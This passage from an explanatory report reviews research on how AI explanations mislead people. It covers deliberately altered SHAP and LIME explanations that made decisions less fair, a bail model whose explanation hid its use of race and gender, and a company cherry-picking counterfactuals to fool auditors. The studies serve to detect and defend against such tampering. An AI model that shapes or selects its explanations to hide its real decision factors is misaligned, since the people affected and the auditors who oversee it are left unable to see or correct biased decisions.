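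*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with real language-model explanations. Users found 36% of the models' reasoning texts unhelpful and trusted those answers less, which helped them because most of those answers were wrong. The more an explanation convinced users that an answer was right, the worse they were at detecting mistakes. Users found 72.4% of the explanations that gave both sides helpful. Among the explanations users found helpful, these led to the highest accuracy and the least trust in wrong answers.

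### Explanations altered to make decisions less fair

The errors discussed so far were accidental, whether real or simulated. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether deliberately altered feature-importance explanations could make people treat two groups differently. Each participant made 15 decisions on one of four tasks. Some saw ordinary SHAP or LIME explanations and others saw altered ones, with about 60 to 90 people per explanation type on each task. The AI's predictions were the same for everyone.

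| Task | What the altered explanations favoured | Were decisions less fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | "Yes" for men, "no" for women | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | "Yes" for Black defendants, "no" for white defendants | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Is this text biased? | "Yes" for Democratic-leaning texts, "no" for Republican-leaning ones | Yes (p < 0.01) |
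| Is this text toxic? | "Yes" if it targeted white people, "no" if it targeted Black people | Possibly (p < 0.1) |

Li and Yin measured fairness by how much two kinds of error differed between the groups: a wrong "yes", such as predicting that someone would reoffend who did not, and a wrong "no". On each task, they reported that the altered explanations had a clear or borderline effect on people's decisions in the intended direction for only one of the two.

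Participants don't seem to have noticed that the explanations had been altered. They rated them about as transparent, useful and understandable as other people rated the ordinary ones, and trusted the AI about as much. This evidence is indirect because each person saw only one kind of explanation. Still, it means that a company could not rely on user ratings to detect tampering with its explanations.

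The researchers also altered explanations to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be right. Accuracy rose on three of the four tasks, and again the ratings did not change. An explanation that influences people without their noticing can therefore help or harm them, depending on who chooses the answers it steers them towards.

### Why omissions are harder to notice than false statements

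A loan officer can check a false statement, such as a claim that an applicant missed two payments, against the payment record. If the explanation instead omits the applicant's savings, she has nothing to look up. She has to remember on her own that savings matter, notice that they are missing, and suspect that they were left out for some reason other than having little effect. Every focused explanation leaves factors out, so a missing one doesn't look suspicious. If she carefully checks the two factors she is shown and both are correct, she may even become more confident in the wrong advice.

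Checking whether an explanation predicts the AI's answers doesn't solve this. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone under 25. In the lender's files, everyone under 25 has held their oldest account for less than six years, and everyone else has held theirs for longer. The rule "refuse if the oldest account is under six years old" then matches every decision the model makes on those files. An officer could test the rule on thousands of them without finding an exception, and never learn that the model uses age.

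Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that such explanations can exist and tested one on experts in law and criminal justice. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust it when shown an explanation that left out both and mentioned acceptable factors, such as earlier time in jail, than when shown the model itself. Because the explanation also added reassuring factors, the result doesn't isolate the effect of omission. The experiment also measured trust in the model, not decisions about particular defendants.

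Requiring companies to state how they choose explanations would not fully prevent them from misleading auditors. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a company that can choose among several true counterfactuals for the same person. Its real rule, hidden from auditors, is to choose the one that changes the fewest facts, but that one involves changing the person's gender. To avoid showing it, the company picks another counterfactual and announces a different, plausible rule that ranks its choice first. An auditor who sees only the explanations and the announced rule finds nothing wrong. The company would have less room to do this if it had to commit to a rule before seeing any cases.

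### Would greying out the other factors help?

A display could grey out less important factors instead of hiding them, as Lai and colleagues did with words in film reviews. The officer could then still see the savings figure and notice that it is wrong.

That works only if people read the grey rows. The grey colour marks the savings as safe to skip, when the officer needs to read them. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people shown explanations were less likely to open all the evidence, even though it was one click away. People may be more likely to see a grey row because it doesn't need a click, but they may still pay it little attention.

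No experiment seems to have compared greyed-out factors with deleted ones. A direct test could give loan officers files in which the AI is wrong because of a false entry in a minor factor. One group would see only the two main factors, another would see all nine with the seven minor ones in grey, and a third would see all nine in the same colour. If greying keeps the information available, the second group should catch about as many false entries as the third, and more than the first.
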